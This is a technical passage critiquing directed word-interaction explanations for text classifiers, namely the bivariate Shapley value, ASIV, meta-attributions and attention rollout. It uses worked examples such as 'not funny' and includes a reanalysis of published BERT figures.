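The terms in which both words are present cancel, leaving a comparison between i without j and j without i. The direction therefore depends only on which word contributes more when the other is absent. For "not funny", the difference is 1/2 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.25, which matches 0.40 − 0.15.

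It follows that the gap between two arrows contains no information about how the two words interact. Suppose a different classifier gives "not" and "funny" the same values as before when they are alone, but simply adds them when they occur together, so that v for the pair is −0.3 instead of 0.4. The arrows become:

| Classifier | Mixed difference | funny→not | not→funny | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
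| running example | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| adds the two values | 0 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.25 |

The interaction of 0.7 raises both arrows by 0.35, so it doesn't change the gap between them. Lu and colleagues expect funny→not to be the stronger arrow because of how negation works, and by this measure it is. But the gap exists because "not" alone pushes more towards Negative than "funny" alone does, so it would be just as large in a classifier that had learned nothing about negation.

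*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) studies how to divide the revenue from a machine-learning model among the people who supplied its training data. It proves that the difference between two players' ordinary Shapley values is a weighted sum of the same terms as above, v(T with i) − v(T with j). The weights for the arrows are the paper's weights multiplied by (t + 1)/n, so larger contexts count for more.

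The direction of a pair of arrows is thus close to a comparison of two single-word scores. If "worst" scores higher than "surprisingly" in every context, it has both the higher Shapley value and the larger incoming number of the pair. The two comparisons can disagree only if the higher-scoring word changes with the context. In a three-word text, suppose i scores 0.3 higher than j when the third word is absent and 0.2 lower when it is present. Then i has the higher Shapley value, by 0.05, but E(i|j) is smaller than E(j|i) by about 0.017. Such reversals surely occur in real reviews, though they reflect the third word more than the effect i and j have on each other.

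### A classifier with no interactions

A purely additive classifier is a simple test of whether arrows represent interactions. It gives each word i a fixed weight a(i) and adds up the weights of the words that are present, so no word ever changes what another contributes. Every marginal contribution of i is then a(i). The weights in the formula for E(i|j) add up to 1/2, so

E(i|j) = a(i)/2 for every j.

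The graph has many arrows even though the words don't interact. The imaginary classifier always gives "not" 0.45 and "funny" −0.05, yet the arrow funny→not weighs 0.225 and the arrow not→funny weighs −0.025. A six-word review with no zero weights has 30 arrows, and the five arrows into any one word have the same weight.

Dhamdhere and colleagues adopt the dummy axiom, which applies to a word that adds the same amount in every context. The word's individual score must equal that amount, and every pair that includes the word must score zero. The symmetric indices meet both requirements, but the bivariate Shapley value can give such a pair a nonzero score.

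Baniecki and colleagues note the same leakage of individual effects. In their example formula, one input has its own effect and also interacts with a second input. Half of the individual effect ends up in an entry meant for the pair, even when they set the interaction to zero. Integrated Hessians leak in the opposite direction, putting part of the interaction into the terms for single words.

In the IMDB review, "The" and "movie" probably have no effect on the network, since their Shapley values are zero and they have no incoming arrows. Yet both have outgoing arrows. The arrow The→worst is correct by the definition because "worst" contributes when "The" is present, but "worst" would also contribute without "The". The drawing can therefore mislead readers into thinking that "The" affects "worst".

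Comparing E(i|j) with the rest of i's Shapley value, which comes from contexts without j, does not fix this in general. The comparison correctly finds no interaction in the additive classifier, where the two halves are equal, but it can go wrong in other cases. Suppose that in "bad, awful film", "bad" and "awful" each have a value of 0.4 alone and 0.4 together, and "film" does nothing. The Shapley value of "bad" is 0.2, of which 0.067 comes from contexts with "film" and 0.133 from contexts without it, so "film" seems to halve the contribution of "bad". This happens because when "film" has arrived before "bad", "awful" is more likely to have arrived too, and "awful" makes "bad" redundant. Lu and colleagues object in passing that the measure picks up noise because its contexts overlap, and this example shows one way other words can distort an arrow.

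The graph can still be useful despite the leakage. In an additive classifier, the words with the largest positive weights also have the largest numbers on their incoming arrows, so ranking words by those numbers can find the important ones. But an additive classifier has no interactions between words, so a good ranking is not evidence that the arrows have captured interactions.

### Which question the arrows answer

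Asking what "surprisingly" still adds once "worst" is there is perfectly legitimate, and the answer can differ from what "worst" adds once "surprisingly" is there. Suppose, with invented values in which "surprisingly" this time counts towards Negative, that v is 0.4 for "surprisingly", 1 for "worst" and 1 for both. Then

E(surprisingly|worst) = 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 0

E(worst|surprisingly) = 1/2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3.

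The mixed difference is 1 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4. It shows that the two words overlap, but not which one the decision could do without. The arrows show that this word is "surprisingly", since deleting it leaves the score unchanged, whereas deleting "worst" lowers the score to 0.4.

Masoomi and colleagues argue that a symmetric explanation would miss such a case. The mixed difference alone does miss it, but the Shapley–Taylor scheme also reports each word's value in isolation. In a two-word text, these numbers are enough to reconstruct the arrows. "Surprisingly" adds 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 after "worst", and "worst" adds 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 after "surprisingly", which is twice the weight of its arrow. In longer texts, the reconstruction is no longer exact because the two methods weight contexts differently, but the arrow is still the sum of what i does without j and how much j changes that.

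Statisticians have long asked the same kind of question when choosing inputs for a model. *Feature Selection* (2016) describes conditional mutual information maximization, which adds inputs to a set one at a time, each time looking for the one that provides the most information about the label given the inputs already in the set. An input that duplicates an earlier one scores badly, however informative it is alone. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) shows that selecting inputs by conditional mutual information favours relevant inputs and keeps redundancy low. These methods work on whole datasets and the bivariate Shapley value explains a single decision, but both measure what one input adds when another is already available.

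The parallel extends to the asymmetry. Let I(i) be the information that input i gives about the label, and I(i|j) the information it gives when j is already known. The information in both inputs together is I(j) + I(i|j), which also equals I(i) + I(j|i). Therefore I(i|j) − I(j|i) = I(i) − I(j), and the joint term has again cancelled. If I(i|j) is larger than I(j|i), then i is the more informative input; it does not follow that j has a stronger effect on i than i has on j. The 2021 paper also argues that classical information theory cannot separate redundant from synergistic contributions, and it uses a finer decomposition to do so. An arrow of the bivariate Shapley value needs a similar decomposition before anyone can use it to draw conclusions about interaction.

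The weight on j→i is therefore half of what i adds when j is present, averaged over the other words. A very small weight on an arrow into a word that clearly matters elsewhere is a reason to suspect redundancy, although cancellation or a score near its ceiling can also make the weight small. A large weight is no evidence that j affects i at all. Measuring how much j changes i's contribution requires subtracting what i contributes in the same context without j, which the bivariate Shapley value does not do.

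## The asymmetric Shapley interaction value and whether it is asymmetric

Lu and colleagues published the asymmetric Shapley interaction value (ASIV) in the Findings of ACL in July 2023. For an arrow j→i, ASIV takes what token i contributes in a context that contains j and subtracts what i contributes in the same context without j, a step that the bivariate Shapley value leaves out. It then combines these differences over all such contexts. The result measures how much j changes the contribution of i, but the formula gives the same number for i→j, so the unequal arrows in the published graphs need another explanation.

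### The definition

For two single tokens, the formula is

ASIV(j→i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × { [v(S with i) − v(S)] − [v(S with i, without j) − v(S without j)] },

where the sum runs over every context S that contains j and leaves out i. The weights and the first square bracket are those of the bivariate Shapley value E(i|j). Only the second square bracket is new.

In "not funny", the only context for the arrow not→funny is "not" alone, with a weight of 1/2. "Funny" contributes 0.3 when "not" is present and −0.4 when it is absent, so the arrow weighs 1/2 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.35. For funny→not, the contributions are 0.8 and 0.1, so this arrow also weighs 1/2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.35. The bivariate Shapley values for the same two arrows were 0.15 and 0.40.

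Lu and colleagues also write ASIV as an average over the orders of arrival in which j comes before i. For each order, they take how much i adds to the tokens before it and subtract how much i would add if j were removed from those tokens. They call the two forms equivalent, but the second gives values twice as large. The weights in the first formula add up to 1/2, while the second form divides by the number of orders in which j precedes i, so its weights add up to 1. On the second scale, both arrows in "not funny" weigh 0.7. The factor of two is the same for every arrow, so it can't create a direction, but it matters when comparing published figures because Lu and colleagues estimate ASIV by averaging over sampled orders.

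They object that the bivariate Shapley value is noisy because the contexts it averages over have words in common. ASIV uses the same overlapping contexts, so the overlap can't be the whole problem. The improvement comes from the subtraction. In the earlier example "bad, awful film", where "film" does nothing, the bivariate Shapley value made "film" appear to halve the contribution of "bad", because "awful" was often present too. In ASIV, "awful" is present or absent in both halves of each difference, so film→bad gets a weight of exactly zero. Every arrow is also zero for a classifier that only adds up fixed word weights. ASIV therefore removes the single-word effects that make the bivariate arrows hard to interpret as interactions.

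### Why the two directions are equal

Lu and colleagues do not take the next step, which needs only their formula. Every context S that contains j and leaves out i consists of j and a smaller context T that contains neither. Writing S as "T with j" turns the expression in curly brackets into

v(T with i and j) − v(T with j) − v(T with i) + v(T).

This is the mixed difference, which stays the same when i and j trade places. If T has t tokens, S has t + 1, so the weight becomes

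w(t) = (t + 1)! × (n − t − 2)! / n!,

which depends only on the size of T. The sum for i→j runs over the same contexts T with the same weights and the same mixed differences. Therefore ASIV(j→i) = ASIV(i→j) for every classifier, every text and every pair of tokens.

The form based on orders leads to the same conclusion. Swapping i and j in any order where j comes first, with all other tokens left in place, gives an order that counts towards the opposite arrow. The other tokens present when the later of the two arrives are the same as before, so the new order contributes the same mixed difference. The swap pairs each order for one arrow with exactly one order for the other.

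The replacement strategies that Lu and colleagues compared do not affect the argument. They change how one calculates v(S), but the argument holds for any v that depends only on which words remain.

The two bivariate arrows between a pair of words differ only because of what each word contributes without the other. ASIV subtracts those contributions, which removes the direction. For "not funny", 0.15 − (−0.20) and 0.40 − 0.05 both equal 0.35.

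### A known index with a different weighting

Dividing w(t) by the weight in the Shapley interaction index leaves (t + 1)/n. ASIV is thus the Shapley interaction index with larger contexts counted more heavily. For six tokens, the total weights are:

| Other tokens present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Multiplier (t + 1)/n | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |
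| ASIV, first formula | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| ASIV, average over orders | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Game theorists had already defined an index with the weights in the last row. In *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, Marichal and Roubens add players one at a time, stop as soon as both members of a pair have arrived, and take the pair's mixed difference given the other players present. Their weight for a pair is 2 × (t + 1)! × (n − t − 2)! / n!, which is twice w(t). They present the index as a measure for an unordered set of players. The index was established by January 2005, when a journal accepted *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, by Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, which covers it alongside the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices.

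The choice of weights can even change the sign of the interaction. For the earlier classifier that needs two of three harsh words, the Shapley interaction index was 0 and the Shapley–Taylor index was 1/3. ASIV, averaged over orders, is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3, because it gives more weight to the context that contains the third word, where the mixed difference is negative.

Marichal and Roubens also connect their index to the potential, a function from which one can derive Shapley values. Their result implies that ASIV, in its first form, is the amount by which i's Shapley value changes when j is permanently deleted. In "not funny", the Shapley value of "not" is 0.45, and it would be 0.1 if the review consisted of "not" alone. For "funny", the corresponding values are −0.05 and −0.4. The difference is 0.35 in both cases.

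In game theory, this equality is called balanced contributions, and it goes back to work by Myerson in 1980. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, describe it as a fairness property: removing player j affects player i's payoff as much as removing i affects j's. The Shapley value is the only value that has this property and whose payoffs add up to the total. Deleting one word and measuring the change in another's Shapley value therefore can't reveal a direction of influence, because the change is the same whichever of the two words is deleted.

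Baniecki and colleagues reach the same result in a small case. For the two-input function x₁ + x₁x₂², they calculate an ASIV of half the interaction term in each direction. They describe the method as averaging the mixed difference and splitting it between the two directions, yet they list it under "directional" methods.

### Groups of words

Lu and colleagues define ASIV for two groups of words and treat single tokens as a special case. Let A be the group whose contribution one measures and B the group that is present or absent. Each group enters the game as one player, which Fujimoto and colleagues call a macro player. The game then has m = n − |A| − |B| + 2 players, and the arrow B→A has the weight

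Σ [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × { [v(S with A) − v(S)] − [v(S with A, without B) − v(S without B)] },

where S contains B and leaves out A. Here |S| has to count B as one player. If it counted words, then for a two-word B, a one-word A and a context containing everything else, the formula would call for the factorial of −1.

The same substitution works here. Each S consists of B and a context T, the expression in curly brackets is the mixed difference of the two groups, and the weight depends only on m and the size of T. So the arrows A→B and B→A are equal, even if one group has one word and the other has five.

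Grouping does add information about combinations. In "not very funny", with "not very" as one group and "funny" as the other, both arrows have a weight of half of v(all three) − v("not very") − v("funny"). This combines the interactions of "funny" with "not" and with "very", and any effect that needs all three words, without separating them. The three-word effect can be isolated by measuring how much one word changes the interaction between the other two, but Fujimoto and colleagues show that the result is the same whichever word is chosen, so larger groups do not restore a direction.

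### The published arrows

The main example in Lu and colleagues' paper is "you might not buy the ideas", which BERT labelled Negative. The table groups their ASIV estimates by word pair, listing first the word with the larger incoming arrow. In the first row, not→buy is 0.0814 and buy→not is 0.0392.

| Pair | Arrow into the first word | Arrow into the second word | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
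| "buy", "not" | 0.0814 | 0.0392 | 0.0422 |
| "buy", "the" | 0.0028 | −0.0558 | 0.0586 |
| "buy", "you" | 0.0418 | 0.0131 | 0.0287 |
| "buy", "might" | 0.0411 | 0.0256 | 0.0155 |
| "buy", "ideas" | −0.0008 | −0.0353 | 0.0345 |
| "not", "the" | 0.1045 | 0.1026 | 0.0019 |
| "not", "you" | 0.0989 | 0.0883 | 0.0106 |
| "not", "might" | 0.0444 | 0.0149 | 0.0295 |
| "not", "ideas" | 0.1151 | 0.0712 | 0.0439 |
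| "the", "you" | 0.0171 | 0.0167 | 0.0004 |
| "the", "might" | 0.0378 | 0.0325 | 0.0053 |
| "the", "ideas" | −0.0233 | −0.0531 | 0.0298 |
| "you", "might" | 0.0545 | 0.0107 | 0.0438 |
| "you", "ideas" | 0.0189 | −0.0214 | 0.0403 |
| "might", "ideas" | 0.0112 | −0.0287 | 0.0399 |

If these values were exact, the two arrows in each pair would be equal. Some pairs come close, such as "not" and "the" with 0.1045 and 0.1026. Others differ more, such as might→not (0.0444) and not→might (0.0149), or not→buy (0.0814) and buy→not (0.0392). The largest gap is between the→buy (0.0028) and buy→the (−0.0558).

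The formula allows no gaps, so the gaps must come from the estimation, either through sampling error or because the program computes something other than the formula.

Lu and colleagues averaged 500 samples for each arrow. Each sample is a mixed difference for one random order of arrival, with random words in place of the missing ones. The paper does not report how much the samples vary, so estimating the error requires an assumption. If the samples are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of one arrow is 0.5/√500, or about 0.022, and that of the gap between two separately estimated arrows is about 0.032. The standard deviation would be 0.5 if the mixed difference were 1 in an eighth of the samples, −1 in another eighth, and 0 in the rest, which is plausible for a confident classifier given partly random text.

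The 15 gaps in the table have a root-mean-square size of 0.033, so sampling error of this size could produce them. The gap for "might" and "not" is 0.9 standard errors, the one for "not" and "buy" is 1.3, and the largest is 1.9. If the standard deviation were 0.2, however, the standard error of a gap would be only 0.013. The largest gap would then be more than four standard errors, and sampling error would be an unlikely explanation.

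The matrix for the Shapley interaction index in the same paper is symmetric to four decimal places, although it is also estimated from random samples. The program presumably estimated each pair once and used the result for both entries. Part of the visible contrast between the "symmetric" and "asymmetric" graphs may therefore come from how the program filled in the matrices.

Sampling was also unnecessary for a text this short if a fixed placeholder replaces the removed words. Six tokens have 64 possible selections, so 64 classifier runs give every arrow exactly, while sampling takes 60,000 evaluations (30 arrows, 500 samples per arrow and four values of v per sample). If the replacement words are random, using the same set of them for both directions removes all the gaps between the two.

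### A pattern in the gaps

The sizes of the gaps are compatible with chance, but their directions are suspiciously consistent. The six words can be ranked "buy", "not", "the", "you", "might", "ideas" so that, in all 15 pairs, the larger of the two arrows points to the higher-ranked word. If the direction of each gap were an independent coin toss, such a ranking would exist about 2% of the time.

The paper's second published example, "a waste of good performances", has the same property. Its ten gaps fit the ranking "of", "good", "a", "performances", "waste", and they would fit some ranking by chance about 12% of the time. The probability that both examples would do so by chance is about 1 in 390. Independent errors in each arrow are therefore a poor explanation, although two examples and a pattern noticed after the fact are not a rigorous test.

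A ranking arises naturally if each word has one hidden number and the gap between the two arrows joining a pair of words depends on the difference between the words' numbers. This could happen in at least two ways. The program might reuse the same random orders or replacement words for all arrows into a word, so that they share an error. Or it might not fully subtract a word's own effect, which would produce gaps like those of the bivariate Shapley value. The published figures fit both explanations. Lu and colleagues have released their code, and running it with several random seeds would distinguish the two, because shared sampling errors would change the ranking from run to run, while an incomplete subtraction would largely preserve it.

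### The linguistic interpretations

Lu and colleagues interpret the gaps as facts about language. They expect might→not to be stronger than not→might because "might" is less informative than "not" about whether the review is negative. This argument about how much each word contributes could support a difference between bivariate Shapley values, but ASIV subtracts what each word contributes without the other.

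For the other pair, they argue that not→buy should be stronger because "not" modifies "buy". But for "not funny", which also pairs a negation with the word it negates, they expected funny→not to be stronger because "funny" further modifies "not". Since this kind of explanation can fit either direction, it doesn't support the one that came out larger.

The second example also fits these interpretations poorly. Lu and colleagues expect important words to have strong incoming arrows and weak outgoing ones. In "a waste of good performances", "waste" is surely the most important word for a Negative label, yet its outgoing arrow is stronger than its incoming one in all four of its pairs. "Of" is the only word whose incoming arrow is stronger than its outgoing one in every pair.

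They also count it in ASIV's favour that it gives positive values to "not" with "might" and "not" with "buy", whereas the two competing methods give negative ones:

| Pair | ASIV | Bivariate Shapley value | Shapley interaction index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "might" and "not" | 0.0444, 0.0149 | −0.0095, −0.0203 | −0.0152 |
| "not" and "buy" | 0.0814, 0.0392 | −0.0248, −0.0194 | −0.0359 |

The contrast with the Shapley interaction index can't come from direction, because both methods average the same mixed differences. It could arise because ASIV gives larger contexts more weight, if "not" and "buy" reinforce each other only when much of the sentence is present. Noise could also explain part of it. The Shapley interaction index was estimated from 1,000 samples per pair. If the standard deviation is again assumed to be 0.5, the standard error would be 0.016, and the value for "might" and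 "not" would be indistinguishable from zero.

If both directions estimate the same quantity, it makes sense to average them into one number per pair, which doubles the number of samples. "Not" and "buy" then get 0.060 and "might" and "not" get 0.030, with a standard error of about 0.016 under the same assumption. The four strongest pairs in the sentence all include "not", which supports the modest conclusion that the negation interacts with much of the rest of the text. But the strongest pair is "not" and "the", at 0.104, ahead of "not" and "buy", the pair that Lu and colleagues say people would consider more important.

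## Direction from gradients, attention and causal order

An average of mixed differences assigns equal values to the two arrows between a pair of words whenever it gives each context the same weight in both directions. A real direction of influence therefore has to come from something other than how v changes when the two words are added or removed. Researchers have looked for it in the classifier's gradients, in a causal order among the words, and in the attention weights that determine which tokens a network takes information from.

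### A word's score as a game

Baniecki and colleagues start with an attribution method, meaning any rule that gives each word a score, and measure how much every other word influences the score of word i. They call this influence a meta-attribution. Word i stays in the text throughout, while the other words come and go. Let φᵢ(S) be the score that the method gives i when only i and the words in S remain. This defines a game whose players are the other n − 1 words, and the weight of the arrow j→i is the Shapley value of j in that game:

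M(j→i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ φᵢ(S with j) − φᵢ(S) ],

where the sum runs over every context S that leaves out both i and j.

The solo effect of i is φᵢ(∅), its score when all the other words are blank. The solo effect and the arrows into i add up exactly to i's score in the full text, because the Shapley values of the other words sum to the rest of that score. The arrows of the bivariate Shapley value do not give this exact breakdown. Keeping i in place also prevents the leakage that affects integrated Hessians, which vary i and j together.

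The Shapley value can serve as the attribution method. In "not funny", subtracting each word's Shapley value when it appears alone from its value in the full text gives 0.35 for both arrows, as ASIV does. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the two arrows are always equal and that each is half the Shapley–Taylor index of the pair. Suppose three words raise the classifier's score by 0.6, but only when all three are present. Each word then has a Shapley value of 0.2, which the second step splits equally between the other two words, so every arrow weighs 0.1.

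The equality also follows from balanced contributions. In its first form, ASIV is the change in i's Shapley value when j is deleted from the full text. The Shapley-based meta-attribution averages such changes over the full text and shortened versions of it. Meta-attributions can therefore have a direction only if the scores come from a method other than the Shapley value.

### Eight measures on one formula

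Baniecki and colleagues compare the measures on a small function, f = x₁ + x₁x₂², where zero stands for a missing input. Input 1 contributes x₁ on its own, while input 2 has no effect alone. The remaining term is an interaction, which they call I = x₁x₂².

Three attribution methods score the two inputs as follows:

- Gradient × input multiplies each input by the slope of f with respect to it. This gives x₁(1 + x₂²) = x₁ + I for input 1, and x₂ × 2x₁x₂ = 2I for input 2.
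- Integrated gradients averages the slopes as the inputs fade in, which gives x₁ + I/3 and 2I/3.
- The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, which gives x₁ + I/2 and I/2.

All three give input 1 a solo score of x₁ and input 2 a solo score of 0. Subtracting the solo scores leaves the arrows in the last three rows:

| Measure | Input 1 itself | Input 2 itself | 2→1 | 1→2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
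| Shapley value applied to its own output | x₁ + I/4 | I/4 | I/4 | I/4 |
| Integrated Hessians | x₁ + I/9 | 4I/9 | 2I/9 | 2I/9 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | x₁ | 0 | I (undirected) | I (undirected) |
| Bivariate Shapley value | x₁ + I/2 | x₁/2 + I/2 | x₁/2 + I/2 | I/2 |
| ASIV | not defined | not defined | I/2 | I/2 |
| Meta-attribution, Shapley value | x₁ | 0 | I/2 | I/2 |
| Meta-attribution, integrated gradients | x₁ | 0 | I/3 | 2I/3 |
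| Meta-attribution, gradient × input | x₁ | 0 | I | 2I |

The bivariate row puts E(i|j) on the arrow j→i, whereas Baniecki and colleagues print those two arrows the other way round. The bivariate arrows differ only by the leaked half of x₁. Only the two gradient-based rows have unequal arrows that contain nothing but the interaction. However, gradient × input overstates the interaction's size, because its scores add up to x₁ + 3I when the output is x₁ + I.

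The integrated-gradients arrows differ because of the exponents. Since x₂ is squared, the score responds to it twice as strongly in relative terms, and input 2 gets two thirds of the interaction. With two inputs and a method whose scores add up to the output, the gap between the arrows is always twice the difference between an input's score and its Shapley value, so the direction measures how far the method departs from an equal split. Here integrated gradients gives input 2 I/6 more than the Shapley value does, so the gap is I/3.

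### Does the direction belong to the classifier?

A variation on "not funny" shows what this kind of direction depends on. Let x and y again be the degrees, from 0 to 1, to which "not" and "funny" are present. The three formulas below agree whenever x and y are each 0 or 1, so they give the same four values of v:

| Score | not→funny | funny→not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1x − 0.4y + 0.7xy | 0.35 | 0.35 |
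| 0.1x − 0.4y + 0.7xy² | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 0.1x − 0.4y + 0.7x²y | 0.23 | 0.47 |

These classifiers give the same scores whenever whole words are kept or removed, yet meta-attributions based on integrated gradients give them three different directions. The directions differ because the classifiers' scores differ when a word is only partly present, which never happens in a real review. The direction is a property of the function that the network computes, but it doesn't show which of the two words matters more to the other in any text that a person could write.

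Other attribution methods depend on how the network computes its function as well as on the function itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, at each layer dividing it among the numbers that produced it. When the network multiplies two numbers, AttnLRP, a version for networks with attention, gives each factor half the credit. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result depends on how the network groups its multiplications. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2, 3 and 4, so their product is 24. A network that computes (x₁x₂)x₃ gives them scores of 6, 6 and 12, while one that computes x₁(x₂x₃) gives them 12, 6 and 6.

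Meta-attributions have the same problem. Setting any input to zero makes the product zero, so each score comes entirely from interaction and splits equally between the other two inputs. In the network that computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the arrow x₁→x₃ has weight 6 and x₃→x₁ has weight 3, while the other network swaps these weights. Both networks give the same output for every input, so the direction can't come from the function they compute.

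You and colleagues also trained two small image classifiers that differed only in how their multiplications were grouped. The two classifiers' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, while their integrated gradients scores agreed perfectly. In an ordinary transformer, such as BERT or a current language model, a softmax between the multiplications prevents this regrouping. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in the rule, but not that the scores for any particular text classifier are wrong.

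The halving rule is a convention of AttnLRP rather than a fact about the network, so an explanation that depends on it cannot be defended solely on the ground that the grouping is part of the network's mechanism. An example from Baniecki and colleagues shows how much the choice of method matters. They trained a network with 760 parameters to add and subtract whole numbers, and explained a subtraction whose second number was −5. With AttnLRP, the arrow from the minus sign to −5 weighed +5.38, and the arrow back weighed −1.95. With a Shapley-based method, the two weights would have to be equal.

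### Word pairs in prompts to Gemma 3

Baniecki and colleagues applied meta-attributions with AttnLRP to eight versions of Gemma 3, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Half were only pretrained to predict text, and the other half were also trained to follow instructions. The team wrote 21 prompts, such as a request to classify a radiology report, and averaged the scores over up to 100 tokens of each answer. In the radiology prompt, "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", whereas "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". A symmetric measure could not give the two directions opposite signs. Other strong arrows joined pieces of a single word, such as "class" and "ify", and some negative ones joined repetitions of the same word, which the researchers interpret as redundancy.

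People had marked two to four interacting pairs in each prompt, including "not bad" and "false positive". The test measures recall, the share of these pairs that appear among the strongest K% of all possible arrows, for K up to 15. The paper plots recall as curves but does not state the values in its text. It reports no significant differences between model sizes, but the pretrained versions differed from the instruction-tuned ones. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to pretrained models failing to understand some prompts.

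The recall test doesn't evaluate direction, because it scores each pair by the larger of its two arrows, ignoring signs. For the plain AttnLRP baseline, a pair's score is the absolute value of the sum of its two words' scores, so a pair with scores of 0.5 and −0.5 gets zero and falls to the bottom of the ranking. Baniecki and colleagues chose this rule because they expect single-word methods to fail when the two scores have opposite signs, but it makes the baseline easier to beat. Adding the absolute values of the two scores would have been a stricter comparison.

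They acknowledge that a rigorous comparison would also need faithfulness tests, such as inserting and deleting pairs of tokens. They also note that prompts of 20 or more tokens require approximate Shapley values, and that their theory assumes placeholders for missing words.

You et al. provide separate evidence on how faithful the underlying scores are. They fine-tuned BERT on two collections of film reviews and compared several methods with leave-one-out, which removes one word from the full text and measures the change in the score. AttnLRP had correlations of 0.22 and 0.25 with leave-one-out, and integrated gradients had −0.05 and 0.00. Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard because it gives redundant words almost no credit. When they removed words cumulatively in order of their scores, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant words better than leave-one-out did. Still, drawing conclusions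 from small differences between two arrows is risky when the scores behind them correlate so weakly with the effect of removing a word.

The strongest numerical results in the meta-attribution paper concern networks that match images with captions. One test checks whether an explanation links each named object to the right part of a composite image. For an attention-based explanation of the network CLIP, meta-attributions raised the score from 0.77 to 0.84 with one object and from 0.25 to 0.90 with four. Changing how words were removed altered the results by at most 0.05. In a test on an image generator, the accuracy of locating several named objects rose from 0.612 to 0.803. These gains show that varying the surrounding words helps. However, the caption test measures the influence of words on parts of an image and has no reverse arrow to compare, so the gains do not validate directed arrows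 between words in a text classifier.

### Direction from a causal order

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), by Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige, describes a Shapley value that gives more weight to some orders of arrival than to others, usually by allowing only those in which causes arrive before their effects. The scores still add up to v(N), but interchangeable players can receive different amounts.

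"Not funny" has only two orders. If "not" must come first, the scores are 0.1 for "not" and 0.3 for "funny". If "funny" must come first, they are 0.8 and −0.4. The score of whichever word comes second includes the whole interaction of 0.7. A fixed order also loses symmetry, most clearly in the earlier example of "bad" and "awful", which are worth 0.4 each alone and 0.4 together. The Shapley value gives each word 0.2, while a fixed order gives 0.4 to the first and nothing to the second, although the classifier treats them identically.

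The causal order describes how the data arose, and the user has to supply it. *Asymmetric Shapley values* distinguishes this use of causality from treating the model's own calculation as a causal process. The order can be partial; as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains, a user who knows only one causal ancestor can place it first and average over all orders of the rest. *shapr* (2025) presents a software package that lets users group inputs of equal standing and order only the groups. The package also computes causal Shapley values, a related method that additionally requires the user to state which groups are confounded, meaning that a hidden common cause affects their members.

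This approach suits data such as medical records, in which age can affect blood pressure but not the reverse. For a review, the obvious candidate is reading order. Each word's score would be the change in v when the word joins those before it, with all later words blank. A six-word review would need only seven classifier runs. But reading order is probably not the causal order, because a reviewer usually has an opinion before writing the first word, and that opinion influences every word. Reading order also does not match BERT's calculation, which works in both directions.

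"Asymmetric" has a different meaning here than in ASIV, where Lu and colleagues use it for the two arrows between a pair of words, although their formula makes the arrows equal. Asymmetric Shapley values give each word one score and have no arrows. They are asymmetric because they treat orders unequally. One could build arrows by averaging mixed differences over only the permitted orders, but if "not" must precede "funny", no order remains for the arrow funny→not, so the direction would only repeat what the user had specified.

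### What an arrow means in an attention graph

A transformer's own attention weights are directional. At each layer, every token has attention weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information it takes from each token. For example, "funny" can take a lot of information from "not" while "not" takes little from "funny". In a graph of these weights, each node is a token at a particular layer, and an arrow j→i means that token i takes information from token j in the step to the next layer.

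A network with twelve layers has twelve sets of such arrows. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed two ways of combining them in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path through the layers and adds up the products. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow from one end of the network to the other. Both methods also give each token an extra arrow to itself, because a layer adds the result of attention to the numbers that already represent the token.

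Suppose "funny" has an attention weight of 0.6 on "not" and 0.4 on itself, while "not" has 0.1 on "funny" and 0.9 on itself. Giving half the total weight to the extra arrows from each word to itself reduces the weights between the words to 0.3 and 0.05, and raises the weights on the words themselves to 0.7 for "funny" and 0.95 for "not". With two identical layers, rollout for not→funny is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.495. For funny→not it is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.083. The first is six times the second, and neither calculation uses the label.

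That omission is one reason such an arrow may not match an effect on the decision. The attention weight determines how much one token takes in from another, but the numbers it takes in may be irrelevant to the label or never reach the marker token that BERT uses for classification. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't distinguish support for a label from opposition to it. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) partly addresses these problems by combining attention with relevance scores and gradients for a chosen class.

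### Comparing attention graphs with replaced tokens

Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout and flow agreed better than raw attention with the effects of blanking out words. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) ran a more demanding test on four language models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 12 tokens in each of 576 prompts, they replaced the token twice with a random one of the same kind and averaged the sizes of the two changes in the model's preference for its answer. They then checked whether graph scores ranked the tokens in the same order, using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

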